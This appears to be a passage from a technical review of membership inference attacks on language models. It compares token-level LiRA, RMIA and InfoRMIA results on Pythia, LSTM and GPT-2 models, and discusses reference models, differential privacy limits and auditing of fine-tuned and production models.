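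Averaging the loss over a text gives every token the same weight, although some tokens are much more informative about membership than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text has two tokens. On the first, the average loss is 1 for IN models and 3 for OUT models, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. On the second, both groups have an average loss of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. The target's losses are 1 and 7, so its average loss is 4, the same as the OUT average. LiRA therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.89, slightly against membership. Scoring the tokens separately gives a ratio of 7.4, in favour of membership, because the first token's loss is typical of IN models and the second token's is equally likely in both groups.

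*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) replaces LiRA's two Gaussians with multivariate Gaussians over all the token losses. If the token losses are independent and each has equal IN and OUT variances, the score is Brännvall's equal-variance formula computed for each token and summed. A token then counts for more when its IN and OUT means are far apart and its loss varies little.

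The full version also accounts for correlations between tokens. A text of 128 tokens has 8,128 pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate from 64 models. Rossi and colleagues therefore use a method called OAS, which blends the measured variances and correlations with a pattern of equal variances and no correlations. They also try sharing the variances and correlations between the IN and OUT groups, which doubles the number of models available for each estimate.

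They tested this on Pythia 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for seven passes over conversations in which people describe themselves. They also trained an LSTM, an older and smaller type of language model, from scratch. They trained 64 models of each type and used each in turn as the target, with the other 63 as references. The table shows the TPR for 10,000 ordinary texts.

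| Score | Pythia, 0.1% FPR | Pythia, 0.01% FPR | LSTM, 0.1% FPR | LSTM, 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, separate variances | 8.7% | 2.7% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Average loss, shared variance | 10.0% | 4.1% | 0.18% | 0.01% |
| Independent tokens, separate variances | 21.8% | 2.4% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| Independent tokens, shared variances | 37.0% | 20.7% | 0.39% | 0.04% |
| Correlated tokens (OAS), separate | 26.3% | 13.8% | 0.45% | 0.15% |
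| Correlated tokens (OAS), shared | 31.0% | 18.8% | 1.03% | 0.87% |

On Pythia, scoring tokens separately with shared variances finds about four times as many members at an FPR of 0.1% as the usual average does, using the same reference models. Most of this gain must come from weighting the tokens differently, because the version that ignores correlations between tokens does best on Pythia. Rossi and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to modelling those correlations. Correlations matter more for the LSTM, which produced the paper's headline figure of "up to 87.5x more" memorisation, but even the best attack finds only about 1% of the LSTM's members.

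The choice depends on the number of reference models. In a larger test with 484 fine-tuned Pythia models, the average loss with a shared variance was slightly better with fewer than 16 reference models. It stopped improving at about 32, while the token-level scores kept improving.

### What this means for a production model

Hayes and colleagues score each text by its loss alone, so the upper bound they claim for weaker attacks applies at most to attacks that use the same signal. On fine-tuned models, scoring by loss alone misses most of the members that token-level scoring can find. None of these studies tried token-level LiRA on pretrained models with a full set of matched references, so it is unclear how much it would add there.

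Their results also do not extend easily to larger models. More parameters and repeated passes over the training data make texts easier to detect, while more data can make them harder to detect. A production model may differ from the test models in size, number of passes and amount of data. A developer could run the attack on small copies of a production model, but extrapolating from those copies is risky because the results are uneven across model sizes.

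An outsider has to use substitutes for matched references. Tao and Shokri used a copy of Pythia saved after its first training step as their only reference. They report that it worked better than references from other models, and that their token-level attack was the strongest they tested on a standard benchmark of pretrained models. After one step, a model has learned almost nothing about language, so its probabilities cannot show which texts are easy to predict. Their score also compares each token's probability with those of all the other tokens in the target's vocabulary, and this comparison probably accounts for most of the attack's success.

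Another approach is to prompt the target for text and fine-tune a reference model on the output. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes this method, but its own attack does not train reference models. The attack concentrates on tokens that the target predicts incorrectly, which carry a stronger signal than correctly predicted ones.

An outsider cannot use any of these substitutes to determine how the target would have behaved if it had not trained on a particular text. The outsider also lacks matched reference models from which to take a threshold with a known FPR. Both high and low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a production model trained on that text.

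### Fine-tuned models

Matching reference models are much easier to make for a fine-tuned model if the auditor has the same pretrained model and similar fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, and often makes several passes over a small dataset. The test covers only the fine-tuning data, because the target and all the references share the same pretraining and the auditor cannot tell by comparing them whether a text was in the pretraining data.

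An attack can work with only a few reference models. Tao and Shokri used four to attack GPT-2 models trained on news articles. RMIA, with 1,000 population records, had an AUC of 87.7% and found 1.6% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Their variant, InfoRMIA, had nearly the same AUC (87.8%) but found 12.0% of members at that FPR. It replaces RMIA's count of population records with an average of logarithms, which avoids ties between high-scoring texts. For a single target model, this gives the same ranking as the confidence ratio alone. In another test on news articles, training the target for four passes over the data instead of one raised InfoRMIA's AUC from 84% to 95%.

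Marek and colleagues attacked fine-tuned Pythia 1B models using offline RMIA with one reference model. They trained the reference model the same way as the target, but on a different part of the fine-tuning data. They also ran an older attack that compares the target's loss with that of the original Pythia model. The table gives average AUCs over four fine-tuning methods, with and without differential privacy.

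| Attack and fine-tuning data | No privacy guarantee | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA, data like the pretraining data | 100% | 78% | 64% |
| RMIA, other data | 98% | 73% | 61% |
| Original model as reference, data like the pretraining data | 97% | 55% | 51% |
| Original model as reference, other data | 88% | 51% | 51% |

Without differential privacy, RMIA separates members from non-members almost perfectly. The original model is a weaker reference, but the two attacks also compute their scores differently, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of a mismatch.

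With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, differential privacy caps the AUC at roughly 53% to 55%, depending on how the guarantee defines a change of one record. RMIA's averages in the last column are well above that, and one result reaches 80%. Either the guarantee did not hold or something other than the target's training distinguished members from non-members.

The reference model is one possible cause. If it trained on the target's non-members, it would be more confident about them than about members, and RMIA could separate the two groups even if the target had learned nothing. An auditor with a single offline reference should therefore keep all the test records, both members and non-members, out of the reference's training set.

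A high AUC also does not show that a model has memorised anything private. Tao and Shokri fine-tuned models on synthetic documents with the personal details marked. The tokens in those details had slightly lower membership scores on average than other tokens, and some of the highest-scoring texts contained no personal details. An auditor concerned about names or account numbers should score those tokens separately.
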